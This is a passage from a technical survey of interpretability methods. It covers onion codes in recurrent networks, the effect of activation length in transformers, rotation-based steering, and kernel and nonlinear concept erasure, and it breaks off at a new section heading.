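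They also designed an onion probe, in which a small classifier picks the most prominent token at each step. The probe subtracts that token's learned vector, at the learned scale for its position, and applies the same classifier to what remains. Because it feeds each of its answers into the next step, the probe was 97 percent accurate using only the final state.

The researchers also trained networks that receive no feedback while they produce the output. With a state of size 64, these networks repeated the sequence perfectly, and the bigram swap succeeded 95 percent of the time. So the linear method can find subspaces in a state this small when they exist, which makes its failure on the autoregressive networks much more informative.

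This control also complicates Csordás and colleagues' explanation of the onion code. They argue that a linear code has to distinguish nearly 300 combinations of token and position in only 64 dimensions, while an onion code needs just 30 directions. But the network without feedback also has 64 dimensions, and it solves the task with a code that a linear probe decodes with 89 percent accuracy, so 64 dimensions are enough for a largely linear solution. Lack of space may favor the onion code, but it doesn't force the network to use it, and feedback may simply make the onion code easier to learn.

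### Success on networks with a linear code

At size 1,024, swapping position subspaces works every time, so the code is linear, yet the onion intervention still succeeds 94 percent of the time. According to Csordás and colleagues, networks without feedback cannot use an onion code, but the intervention works on 98 percent of cases in those networks at the same size. Its success therefore does not show that a network uses an onion code. The onion probe has the same problem, since it is perfectly accurate on the large networks with and without feedback.

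This is because the scale can differ between channels. For example, with two channels, two positions and g = 0, setting β = −1 and b = 2 in the first channel and β = 1 and b = −1 in the second gives scales of (1, 0) for position one and (0, 1) for position two. The first channel then holds only the first token and the second channel only the second, which is an ordinary linear code. The intervention can therefore also fit some linear codes.

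With nine positions, four numbers per channel can't reproduce every such pattern. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention still comes close because the gates in all their networks start open and close in sequence, and channels with different decay rates can together approximate a sharp closing. The intervention does worse on the small networks without feedback (41 percent at size 64), whose gates may follow other patterns. A stricter version could use one scale per position, shared by all channels. This version could not reproduce a code with separate channels for each position, so it would better test for a pure magnitude code.

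Several results together support an onion code at size 64. The linear swaps and probes fail there, although they work on a control network of the same size, and the gates close gradually, as the onion code requires. The 87 percent result also shows that edits of the predicted form work, which the failures of the linear methods could not show.

### Could the intervention supply the tokens?

Like any steering method, the intervention supplies the new value itself. It is also trained on the desired output, unlike the gradient edits in Othello-GPT. But the vector it adds depends only on the old token, the new token and the position, not on the other tokens, of which there can be up to eight. The network therefore has to recover the rest of the output from its own state. The intervention also can't just force the network to output the new token immediately. To change the fifth token, for example,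 it must leave the first four outputs intact and take effect only at the fifth, so it must rely on some way the network keeps track of order.

The number of parameters is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. The intervention has 34 parameters per channel (30 for the tokens and four for the scales), or 2,176 at size 64, which is about the same as the 2,016 degrees of freedom in a rotation of 64 dimensions. A better comparison is a table with a separate vector for every token at every position. That table would need 270 parameters per channel and could fit any code in which each token adds a fixed vector for its position. The onion formula has about an eighth as many parameters and uses the same set of token vectors at all positions, so it can fail on such codes, and it often does on the small networks without feedback.

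One can also write the onion intervention as a swap through an alignment map, which uses the onion probe to split the state into token vectors and a remainder. Csordás and colleagues show that swapping one of these token vectors is equivalent to adding the scaled difference above. However, the source activation then contributes only its token's identity, because the vector comes from the learned table and not from the source run. The reported accuracies measure only the output. One could also compare the edited state with the state the network reaches when it reads the edited list, as with reachable boards in Othello.

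### Later work on codes of this kind

In an onion code, each token adds a vector to the state that doesn't depend on the other tokens, so writing the code is linear, but reading it is nonlinear. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) describes such states as sums of products of a token vector and a position vector, the same kind of product as in the square-and-state probe for Othello-GPT. A linear readout can separate the positions if and only if their vectors are linearly independent. In a pure onion code the position vectors are single numbers, such as 1 and 0.1, and two single numbers are never linearly independent. Whether the onion code contradicts the linear representation hypothesis therefore depends on whether the hypothesis is about how a network combines features or about how one can read them separately.

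Zhang and McCoy fitted such sums to recurrent networks with 256 channels that copy or reverse six tokens. When they replaced the hidden state with the fitted sum, the output was correct 99.97 percent of the time on average, even though linear probes performed poorly at some positions in the GRUs and in LSTMs, another type of gated network. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) also reports close approximations for GRUs that reverse lists of letters. These fits show that tokens and positions combine in a regular way, but not that the networks encode position by scale, because a fitted position vector can have several dimensions.

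Recurrent networks can also use direction to represent time. In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained networks with linear updates to output each input after a fixed delay. With only two dimensions, these networks shrink and rotate every stored input at each step, so older inputs spiral toward zero. An edit that only rescales a stored vector would not account for the rotation.

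*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) cites the onion code as one reason to change sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. A standard autoencoder finds all the directions in a single step. The new version picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts it and repeats the search on the remainder, much as the onion probe does. Each step is linear in the remainder, but the remainder depends on the earlier choices, so the procedure can find features that no single linear readout finds. The experiments used synthetic data and vision models, some of which also process text.

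*Order by Scale* describes a small attention-only transformer that also stores the order of two items in the relative sizes of their vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* tests this causally in a toy model that copies ordered pairs. Rescaling one learned feature swapped the two outputs in 49.8 percent of all cases, and in 77.8 percent of the cases where the feature was active. An analysis that records only whether a feature is present would miss the order. Both results come from toy models, and *Order by Scale* leaves the search for such codes in large language models to future work. Csordás and colleagues think that large models might also need to compress many features into a small space, but they note that an onion code suits reading a list in order or in reverse, not retrieving arbitrary items.

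## Changing the length of a transformer's activations

The smallest recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues encode a token's position in a list in the scale of its vector. A transformer activation also has an overall scale, its length or norm, ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + … + h_d²), where d is the number of coordinates. This length affects the output even though modern transformers divide it out before each computation, because it determines how far later layers can rotate the activation. It is less clear whether networks also store information in the length. Several steering methods assume that they don't, and rotate activations while keeping the length fixed.

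### What normalization removes

Most current language models use *RMSNorm*. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, give it as

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h)

where RMS(h) = ‖h‖/√d and g is a learned vector with one weight per coordinate. Doubling h also doubles RMS(h), so the result stays the same. The older *LayerNorm* subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which removes the overall scale too.

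Each attention or feed-forward block f reads the normalized activation but adds its output to the original one:

h ← h + f(Norm(h))

Suppose h = (3, 4) and the block adds w = (4, −3), which gives (7, 1). If we double h first, the block receives the same normalized input and computes the same w, but the sum is now 2h + w = (10, 5). The addition turns the original activation by 45 degrees and the doubled one by only 27, so the next block receives a different input. Lengthening an activation therefore reduces the effect of later additions on its direction, and shortening it has the opposite effect. After the last block nothing more is added, so the final normalization cancels any rescaling.

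A length that hardly varies between inputs can't hold much information about them. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that lengths at a given layer cluster tightly in four language models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that lengths were fairly concentrated in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma.

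### Entropy neurons

The clearest evidence that networks use normalization comes from *entropy neurons*, which *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studied in the last layer of several language models. These neurons have large output weights, but they write in directions that have almost no effect on the output of the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. Writing along them makes the activation longer, so the final normalization divides the rest of the activation by a larger number. All the scores shrink together, which keeps their order but makes the model less confident.

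For example, suppose the part of the activation that affects the scores has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so after normalization the part that affects the scores is 3/5 as large as before. If two tokens had scores of 2 and 0, they now have scores of 1.2 and 0, and the first token's probability falls from 88 to 77 percent.

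To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its mean value and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated the measurement with the normalization's divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA 2 models. When a model detects repeated text, these neurons lower its confidence, which limits the loss if its prediction is wrong.

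This is good causal evidence, but it does not show that the model stores confidence in the length alone. Rescaling the whole activation at this point would have no effect, because the final normalization would cancel it. Entropy neurons work by increasing the share of the activation that lies in the ignored directions, and this change of direction remains after normalization.

### Swapping length and direction separately

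An interchange intervention could separate the two factors. Take a base activation h and a source activation h′, and transplant only the length, only the direction, and then both. With h = (3, 4) and h′ = (8, 6), whose lengths are 5 and 10, the results are:

| Transplant | New activation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | (‖h′‖/‖h‖) h | (6, 8) |
| Direction only | (‖h‖/‖h′‖) h′ | (4, 3) |
| Both | h′ | (8, 6) |

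As with DAS, we use a hypothesized algorithm to predict the output after each swap. If the direction encodes the variable, transplanting the direction should work as well as transplanting both, and transplanting the length should not change the variable. If the length encodes it, the reverse should happen. If the variable depends on a combination of the two, only the full transplant should work reliably. The swap has to come before the last block, for the reason above. The swap tests only the overall length, so it would miss an onion code, in which the relative sizes of the token vectors matter.

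Nobody appears to have published this experiment on transformers. The closest studies change the length or the direction of an activation without copying either from another input. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared changes of equal size. To move an activation a distance δ, they either multiplied it by 1 ± δ/‖h‖ or rotated it toward a random perpendicular direction by the angle

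θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

They did this at every position in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, where activations typically have lengths of 15 to 25. They measured the loss on ordinary text and the accuracy on subject-verb agreement, which tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to "The dogs run" than to "The dogs runs". The unedited model had a loss of 4.107 and an accuracy of 89.5 percent.

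| Distance δ | Added loss, length | Added loss, direction | Agreement, length | Agreement, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

Rotation damaged the loss more than changing the length did (42.9 times as much at δ = 1), but changing the length did more damage to agreement. An agreement test compares two nearly identical sentences, so damage that affects both equally cancels out. This may explain why agreement survives a rotation that ruins the model's other predictions, but not why it is so sensitive to length. Restoring the original LayerNorm outputs recovered 29.9 percent of the loss caused by length changes and 13.7 percent of the loss caused by rotation, which is consistent with length acting partly through normalization. But Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models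 with RMSNorm, so the result may not apply to most current models.

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) edited activations at an early layer of ten larger models. He kept the direction of the predicted token and the few directions that vary most between prompts, and changed the rest of the activation. Scrambling the direction of this remainder while keeping its length fixed shifted the next-token distribution by 2.846 nats (a measure of how far two distributions differ), while halving its length shifted it by 0.047. This comparison overstates how much more direction matters than length, because the scrambled vector is almost perpendicular to the original, about 2.8 times as far from it as the halved one, and because the next normalization cancels much of the halving. Even so, when Guda applied the edits during text generation, halving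 the length changed 61 percent of the outputs, though mostly in minor ways.

*Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* offers a related test that edits each addition Δ to an activation z. It splits Δ into a parallel part αz, where α = (Δ·z)/‖z‖², and a perpendicular remainder, then scales the two separately. The parallel part changes only the activation's length, unless it is negative enough to reverse the activation. The perpendicular part changes the direction and usually the length too. For example, adding (4, −3) to (3, 4) increases the length from 5 to about 7.1.

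These tests show that later layers respond to length, but not what a given length represents. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Probes given only the length did little better than chance, while probes given activations rescaled to length one did about as well as probes given the originals. This suggests that length carries very little information about these concepts, so transplanting it probably wouldn't transfer them. Confidence would be a more interesting variable to test, because entropy neurons adjust it by changing the length.

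### Steering by rotation

Ordinary steering adds αv to an activation h, where v has length one, and this changes both the length and the direction of h. The squared length goes from ‖h‖² to ‖h‖² + 2α(v·h) + α², so the same α lengthens some activations and shortens others. Three methods avoid changing the length by rotating the activation instead.

Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, first train a linear probe to distinguish activations on true answers from activations on false ones. The probe's weight vector n defines a flat boundary through the origin. If the probe classifies an activation a as untruthful, the method reflects it across this boundary:

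ȧ = (I − 2nnᵀ/(nᵀn)) a

With n = (1, 0), for example, a = (−3, 4) becomes (3, 4), which has the same length. But a mirror image is only as far past the boundary as the original was behind it, and this may be too far or not far enough. A small neural network therefore predicts the angle γ₁ by which to turn a. If γ₂ is the angle between a and ȧ, the final activation is

â = (sin γ₁ / sin γ₂) ȧ + (sin(γ₂ − γ₁) / sin γ₂) a

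Angular Steering, the method of Vu and Nguyen, rotates within a fixed plane. One axis, b₁, is a difference of class means, and the other, b₂, captures how that difference varies across layers. If P(h) is the part of h that lies in the plane, turning it to the angle θ gives

h ← h − P(h) + ‖P(h)‖ (b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

The rest of the activation stays the same. Vu and Nguyen apply this to the normalized input of each block, so the edit does not directly change the residual stream. They test it in 10-degree steps around the circle on shortened versions of six benchmarks, including MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for arithmetic. Accuracy mostly held up, but Qwen2.5-3B got worse over an arc of 120 degrees. With only 100 questions per benchmark, small losses would be hard to detect.

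You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, turn the activation directly toward a target direction μ, again a difference of means. Let u = h/‖h‖ be the activation's direction and θ the angle between u and μ. Then

h ← ‖h‖ [ (sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ) u + (sin(tθ) / sin θ) μ ]

At t = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at t = 1 it points along μ. In between, it follows the shortest arc on the sphere. Unlike fitted curves, this arc gets its shape from the formula rather than from data. A gate sets t for each token, keeping it at zero unless the activation points far enough away from μ. Beyond that threshold, t increases the further the activation points from μ.

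The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with one correct option. ITI (Inference-Time Intervention) is an earlier method that adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads.

| Method | Model | Unedited | ITI | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Householder | Llama 2 7B | 29.6% | 33.7% | 51.8% |
| Householder | Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 39.9% | 52.3% |
| Householder | Mistral 7B | 54.3% | – | 55.0% |
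| Spherical | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 37.7% | 50.0% |
| Spherical | Qwen2.5 7B | 35.9% | 40.2% | 48.7% |

The gains are large except on Mistral, where the difference is well within the standard error of about 2.5 points. But they may come partly from the choice of which activations to edit. In these tests, the model processes each candidate answer, and the most probable one counts as its choice. Both methods mainly edit activations that look untruthful, so they change false answers more than true ones. An edit that made the affected text less probable would then raise accuracy, even if the model made no use of truthfulness. This probably doesn't explain all of the gains, because reflection without the predicted angle also edits only activations that the probe classifies as untruthful, and it left Llama 2 at 30.1 percent. Spherical Steering also beat the methods based on addition when You and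 colleagues removed the gate.

### Does a fixed length prevent damage?

These methods fix an activation's length as a precaution against moving it off the manifold. Because they never vary the length, their success cannot show whether length carries information. The precaution is also weak, because an activation with 4,096 coordinates can still move in 4,095 dimensions when its length is fixed, and so can still leave the manifold.

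Pham and Nguyen report that their edits raised Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) only from 13.71 to 13.72, while a strong setting of ITI raised it to 133.7. Their increase may have been small because the probe classified few activations in that text as untruthful, so few were edited. Spherical Steering preserves each activation's length exactly, but it can still do obvious harm at high strength. When You et al. increased the rotation at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B until 97 percent of its answers were truthful, up from 38 percent, the share of informative answers fell from 96 to 12 percent.

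It is also hard to separate the effect of rotation from that of the gate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) cautions that some of its results with gated rotation mix the two. *GGSS* (2026), a study of bias in models that process images and text, compared rotation with addition under the same gate. The difference was within sampling noise at 4 and 7 billion parameters, but rotation worked significantly better at 12 billion. Keeping the length fixed was not enough, since adding a vector at full strength and then restoring the original length left 72 of 80 responses unusable.

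Aparin and Gaintseva treat length as a variable in its own right. Let r be the activation's length, s the steering direction, and v the direction of the part of the activation perpendicular to s, with s and v both of length one. Their edit is

h ← βr (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

where γ sets the direction and β the length. Spherical Steering toward a fixed γ corresponds to β = 1. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity changed by at most about 2.5 points. Because 1.2 was the largest value they tried, the best length may be greater still.

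This is the clearest evidence that length has an effect of its own. The next block receives the same normalized input whatever β is, so the whole difference must come from how later additions combine with the edited activation. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for other information. A more specific explanation comes from the arithmetic of the residual stream. At γ = 0.7 and β = 1, the part of the activation perpendicular to s has length 0.71r. If its original length was close to r, the rotation has shrunk most of what the activation encodes by almost a third, and later additions can outweigh it. With β = 1.2, the perpendicular part has length 0.86r. Plain addition along s would leave that part at its original size and lengthen the whole activation to about 1.4r.

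Another of their results is harder to explain. Restoring the original length made little difference when they added the same vector to every token, but it made a much bigger difference when they forced every token to the same γ, which requires very large edits to some tokens. A fixed vector barely changes the direction of an activation that is already very long, so the effect of length may come mainly from a few extreme tokens.

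### How much a rotation can learn

Rotation methods are too simple to supply much of the behavior themselves. Angular Steering uses two directions and an angle, and Spherical Steering uses one direction per layer and a few settings for the gate. Both take their directions from average activations, without training on the desired outputs. They can push the model toward a general tendency, such as giving noncommittal answers, but they cannot compute the answer to a particular question.

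Householder Pseudo-Rotation learns more, since its four-layer angle predictor can respond to any pattern in the activation. Pham and Nguyen train the predictor to match the angles between activations on true and false answers. Its output is a single number that sets how far each activation turns, always within the plane of a and n. The predictor may therefore estimate how much correction an answer needs, but the content of any new answer has to come from the model.

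Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) removed most of these restrictions in *Beyond Steering Vector*. They trained a network with 97.6 million parameters to move activations in several steps toward a concept described in words, using the desired text as the training target. On a steering benchmark with a maximum score of 2, the network scored 1.015 for concepts it had not seen in training, compared with 0.762 for prompting the model. A network this large, trained to produce the desired text, could contribute much of the new content itself, so its success is much weaker evidence about how the original model represents the concept.

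## Kernel methods for erasing a nonlinearly encoded concept

Erasure removes information from an activation instead of adding it, so it is less likely than a large trained steering network to supply the output itself. If removing a concept changes the network's behavior, the network may have used that concept. Linear erasure can miss a concept that is encoded nonlinearly, so *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended linear erasure with kernels, which let a linear method work on products and other nonlinear features. The method hid gender in word vectors from the kind of predictor it was trained against, but other predictors still recovered gender almost perfectly. Later methods hide concepts from many more predictors, but they can also damage features that merely correlate with the concept, which makes it look as if the network used a concept that it does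 not use.

### Erasure as a causal test

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the basic test of removing a property from the activations, running the rest of the model, and measuring how its predictions change. A drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model uses the property, because almost any large edit can cause one. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two controls. Removing the same amount of random information should reduce accuracy less, and giving the model the erased property explicitly should restore accuracy.

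The measured effect of erasing a concept can depend heavily on the erasure method. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats. *LEACE* compares INLP with its own one-step formula by removing part of speech from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, one layer at a time. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while the effect of the formula was concentrated in layer 11. Since INLP removes hundreds of dimensions, much of its effect may come from damage to other information. Linear probes predict part of speech best from layers before layer 11, so removing a concept does not always have the largest effect at the layer where it is easiest to read.

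Erasure also tests less than an interchange intervention does. Geiger and colleagues point out that erasure can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that activation patching tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behavior.

### A game between a predictor and a projection

Ravfogel and colleagues start from a linear method that treats erasure as a game. A linear predictor tries to read the concept from an activation, and a projection tries to prevent this:

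min_θ max_P Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

Here xₙ is an activation, yₙ its concept label, θ the predictor's weights and ℓ the loss. The projection P = I − wwᵀ removes the activation's component along the unit vector w. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss and w to raise it. If the projection succeeds, the best linear predictor does no better than guessing.

The linear game has nothing to remove from the product code, where the sign of h₁h₂ means true or false. It becomes useful if we first replace h with a list of features:

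Φ(h) = (h₁², √2 h₁h₂, h₂²)

Both true states now become (1, √2, 1) and both false states become (1, −√2, 1), so a linear predictor can recover the truth value from the middle coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero maps all four states to (1, 0, 1), so no predictor can distinguish them.

A *kernel* is a function that gives the dot product of two feature vectors without computing the features. In this example it is

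κ(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)² = Φ(x)·Φ(y)

The shortcut matters because many useful kernels have a huge number of features. The RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), has infinitely many. A larger γ makes similarity fall faster with distance, so the kernel is sensitive to finer differences. The linear game uses activations only through dot products, so replacing the dot products with a kernel gives the nonlinear version.

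### From features back to an activation

Solving the kernel game directly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of training examples. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore use the Nyström method, which represents each activation by 1,024 numbers whose dot products approximate the kernel. The game does not account for any trace of the concept in the features that this approximation drops.

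The game is then solved by alternating gradient steps for the predictor and the projection. The resulting projection removes one direction of the feature space, along with any other information that varies in that direction.

The last step is the hardest. Later layers of a network expect an ordinary activation, not a list of kernel features, so we need an activation whose features match the erased ones. This is the *pre-image problem*, and it often has no exact solution. In the example, we would need h₁² = 1, h₂² = 1 and h₁h₂ = 0, which is impossible. Ravfogel and colleagues train a small neural network f to find the best compromise by minimizing

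‖PΦ(x) − Φ(f(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ(f(x))‖²

The first term keeps the new activation's features close to the erased ones. The second penalizes whatever remains along the erased direction.

In the example, this loss has four equally good minima, all off-manifold: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The map f can also bring the concept back, because its input is the original activation. It could send both true states to (1, 0) and both false states to (0, 1) without increasing the loss. A linear predictor could then read the truth value from the feature h₁², even though the projection had removed it completely.

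### Gender in word vectors

The main experiment used 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words, measured along the direction between "he" and "she". Because this direction defines the labels, gender was linearly readable before erasure, and every kernel predictor was more than 99 percent accurate.

The erasure worked within the approximate feature space, where a linear predictor was 50.59 percent accurate, compared with 50.58 percent for always guessing the more common label. The table shows the accuracy of gender predictors after the vectors were mapped back to 300 numbers. In the "same kernel" column, the predictors use the same kernel settings as the erasure, while in the polynomial and RBF columns they use settings that were not used for erasure.

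| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel | Polynomial | RBF | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 55% | 97% |
| RBF | 69% | 98% | 96% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 61% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 54% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 65% | 97% |
| Equal mix of kernels | 49% | 98% | 96% | 58% | 97% |

A neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender 97 percent of the time, whichever kernel the researchers had used for erasure. Erasure sometimes failed even when the classifier used the same kernel, though the averages don't show this. With the RBF kernel, accuracy was 49 percent at γ = 0.1 but 89 percent at γ = 0.2. The projection had succeeded in the approximate feature space, so these failures must come from the approximation or from mapping back to ordinary vectors. The relative error of that mapping averaged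 only 1.81 percent, but even a small error can carry information about gender.

Erasing a concept for one kernel may not protect against another, because each kernel gives a linear predictor different features. Suppose h₁, h₂ and h₃ are each 1 or −1, all eight combinations are equally common, and the concept is the sign of h₁h₂h₃. Every quadratic feature then has the same mean for both signs, so a quadratic eraser removes nothing. A cubic kernel's features include h₁h₂h₃ itself, so a linear predictor using them can recover the concept perfectly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) also note in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that linear erasure in a feature space stops only linear predictors in that space. A nonlinear predictor may still predict the concept from the same features.

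The kernels' different features explain only part of the failure. Polynomial kernels have the form (γx·y + α)^d, and two cubic kernels with different positive values of γ and α have the same features with different weights. An exact erasure for one would therefore also work for the other. But after erasure with a cubic kernel, another cubic kernel still predicted gender with 98 percent accuracy, so the approximation and the pre-image step probably cause much of the problem. This weakens the experiment as a test of Ravfogel and colleagues' hypothesis that a single kernel's feature space might contain all the information about gender. They found no such kernel, but a suitable one could also have failed because of the approximation or the pre-image step.

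The erasure did little damage to other information. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgments of word similarity fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. In a separate test on short biographies, the researchers erased gender from BERT activations with an RBF kernel, and a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 76.93 to 74.19 percent. The small loss is less impressive for the word vectors, because their erasure was incomplete. Neither experiment put the edited vectors back into a running network, so the results don't show what information a network uses.

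### Making the activation independent of the concept

Newer methods aim for statistical independence between the erased activation and the concept. If they achieve it, no predictor of any kind can do better than guessing. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information can survive. If X is the original activation, A the concept and Z the erased activation, then

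I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information that Z keeps about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know A. The four states of the product code contain two bits, one of which is the truth value, so Z can keep at most one bit. Keeping h₁ and deleting h₂ reaches this limit. In general, the paper reaches the bound only under strict conditions, including a finite set of possible activations. The bound also does not depend on whether later layers can read the information, so an arbitrary relabeling of the activations could reach it and still be useless to the network.

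Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use a linear projection but choose it with a nonlinear test. They compare the distributions of two classes after projection with the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean κ within class 1 + mean κ within class 2 − 2 × mean κ between classes

With an RBF kernel, this is zero only if the distributions are the same. In the product code, deleting h₂ makes it zero, because h₁ is 1 or −1 equally often in both classes. A linear projection can therefore erase a nonlinear code, and it avoids the pre-image problem because the projected vector is still an ordinary activation. But the projection may have to delete a great many dimensions. Saillenfest and Lemberger can choose how many to keep, trading erasure against preserving other information.

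Akbari and colleagues' Obliviator trains a nonlinear encoder instead. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between kernel features of the encoder's output and kernel features of the concept. For suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only when the output and the concept are independent. Unlike the kernel game, Obliviator applies this measure to the encoder's final output. It alternates between training an encoder and selecting features that preserve other information without correlating with the concept. On fine-tuned BERT models, it brought the accuracy of gender or race predictions close to chance, while the best earlier methods left it 12 to 14 points above chance.

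Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder e and a decoder d with the loss

‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ HSIC(e(x), c)

where c is the concept label and λ sets the strength of erasure. Since the decoder receives c separately, the encoder can leave it out and still allow an accurate reconstruction. Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together preserve as much information as the bound allows. Training on a finite sample guarantees neither condition.

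The table compares these methods on gender and profession in the biographies, using BERT activations. Always guessing the more common gender is correct about 54 percent of the time.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Projection to 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
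| Projection to 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

The two papers train their classifiers separately, so small differences between their results mean little. But the gap between 56 and 74 percent suggests that much of the earlier loss came from the erasure methods rather than from an unavoidable conflict between removing gender and preserving profession. The gender figures also cover only the classifiers the researchers tried.

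### Returning the result to the network

A causal test requires an erased activation that the network can process. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) point out in *MANCE* that Obliviator's output may not even have the number of dimensions the network expects. The encoder of Simai and colleagues has a similar problem, but their decoder can produce an ordinary activation with a different concept value. They used the decoder to steer a language model away from toxic text, lowering its toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074 and raising perplexity from 3.44 to 3.81.

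MANCE edits the activation directly. It trains a neural probe for the concept and computes the probe's gradient, as in the Othello-GPT edits. It then finds the most similar natural activations, estimates the main directions in which they vary, and keeps only the part of the gradient along those directions. It takes a small step and repeats the procedure, training a new probe every eight rounds. The strongest version first removes differences between the classes' means and the largest differences between their covariances.

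Avitan and colleagues tested this version on 13 language models and three concepts, and chose the best result that lowered accuracy on a related control concept by at most 3 points. In the 37 of 39 cases that met this limit, new probes predicted the erased concept no better than chance on average. Obliviator left predictions 4.0 points above chance. A version of MANCE without the restriction to natural directions left them 9.8 points above chance and met the limit in only 30 cases. This supports the idea that edits along the activation manifold do less damage. However, the unrestricted version also had no cap on how far each activation could move, so part of the benefit may come from smaller steps. All of these scores come from probes, not from the models' own behavior.

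### Damage to correlated features

An eraser is trained to make activations with different concept values look alike, without a target answer for each input. If the network still answers correctly after erasure, the answer therefore usually has to come from information already in the activation. Obliviator trained with profession labels is an exception, because its training rewards features that predict profession and could make profession easier to decode than before. For a causal test, it is safer to train the eraser without labels for the behavior under study.

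Erasing a concept can worsen a network's answers even if the network doesn't use that concept. Suppose a network uses a person's profession and ignores gender, but most of the nurses in the data are women. Profession then predicts gender, so making the activations fully independent of gender requires removing some information about profession. The network's answers get worse, which could be mistaken for evidence that it used gender. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives an example in which a verb's identity largely reveals whether it is singular or plural. Deleting the direction that encodes grammatical number leaves most of this information in place, and a projection can remove all of it only by also deleting the verb's identity.

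A probe can also guide the eraser to the wrong feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) trained probes on activations that did not contain the concept. Their accuracy was about 50 percent when the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, but rose as the concept and the task became more correlated, because the probes relied on the task feature. An eraser that follows such a probe would remove the task feature and make it seem that the concept mattered.

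Simai and colleagues measured this kind of damage in a simulation with three hidden factors, one of which they correlated with the concept. Their method kept prediction of the concept at chance and preserved the two unrelated factors, but the correlated factor became harder to recover as the correlation increased. In a real network, we usually don't know which features the erasure will damage.

Removing random information is a poor control for this problem, because random directions are unlikely to affect the same task features. Restoring the erased concept is more informative. If the network had used gender, restoring it should restore the behavior, but if the erasure had damaged information about profession, restoring gender could make up for only part of the loss. Using a balanced dataset for erasure also helps. When Akbari and colleagues strengthened the correlation between race and sentiment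 in the erasure data, removing race reduced sentiment accuracy more.

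## Invertible neural networks as alignment maps

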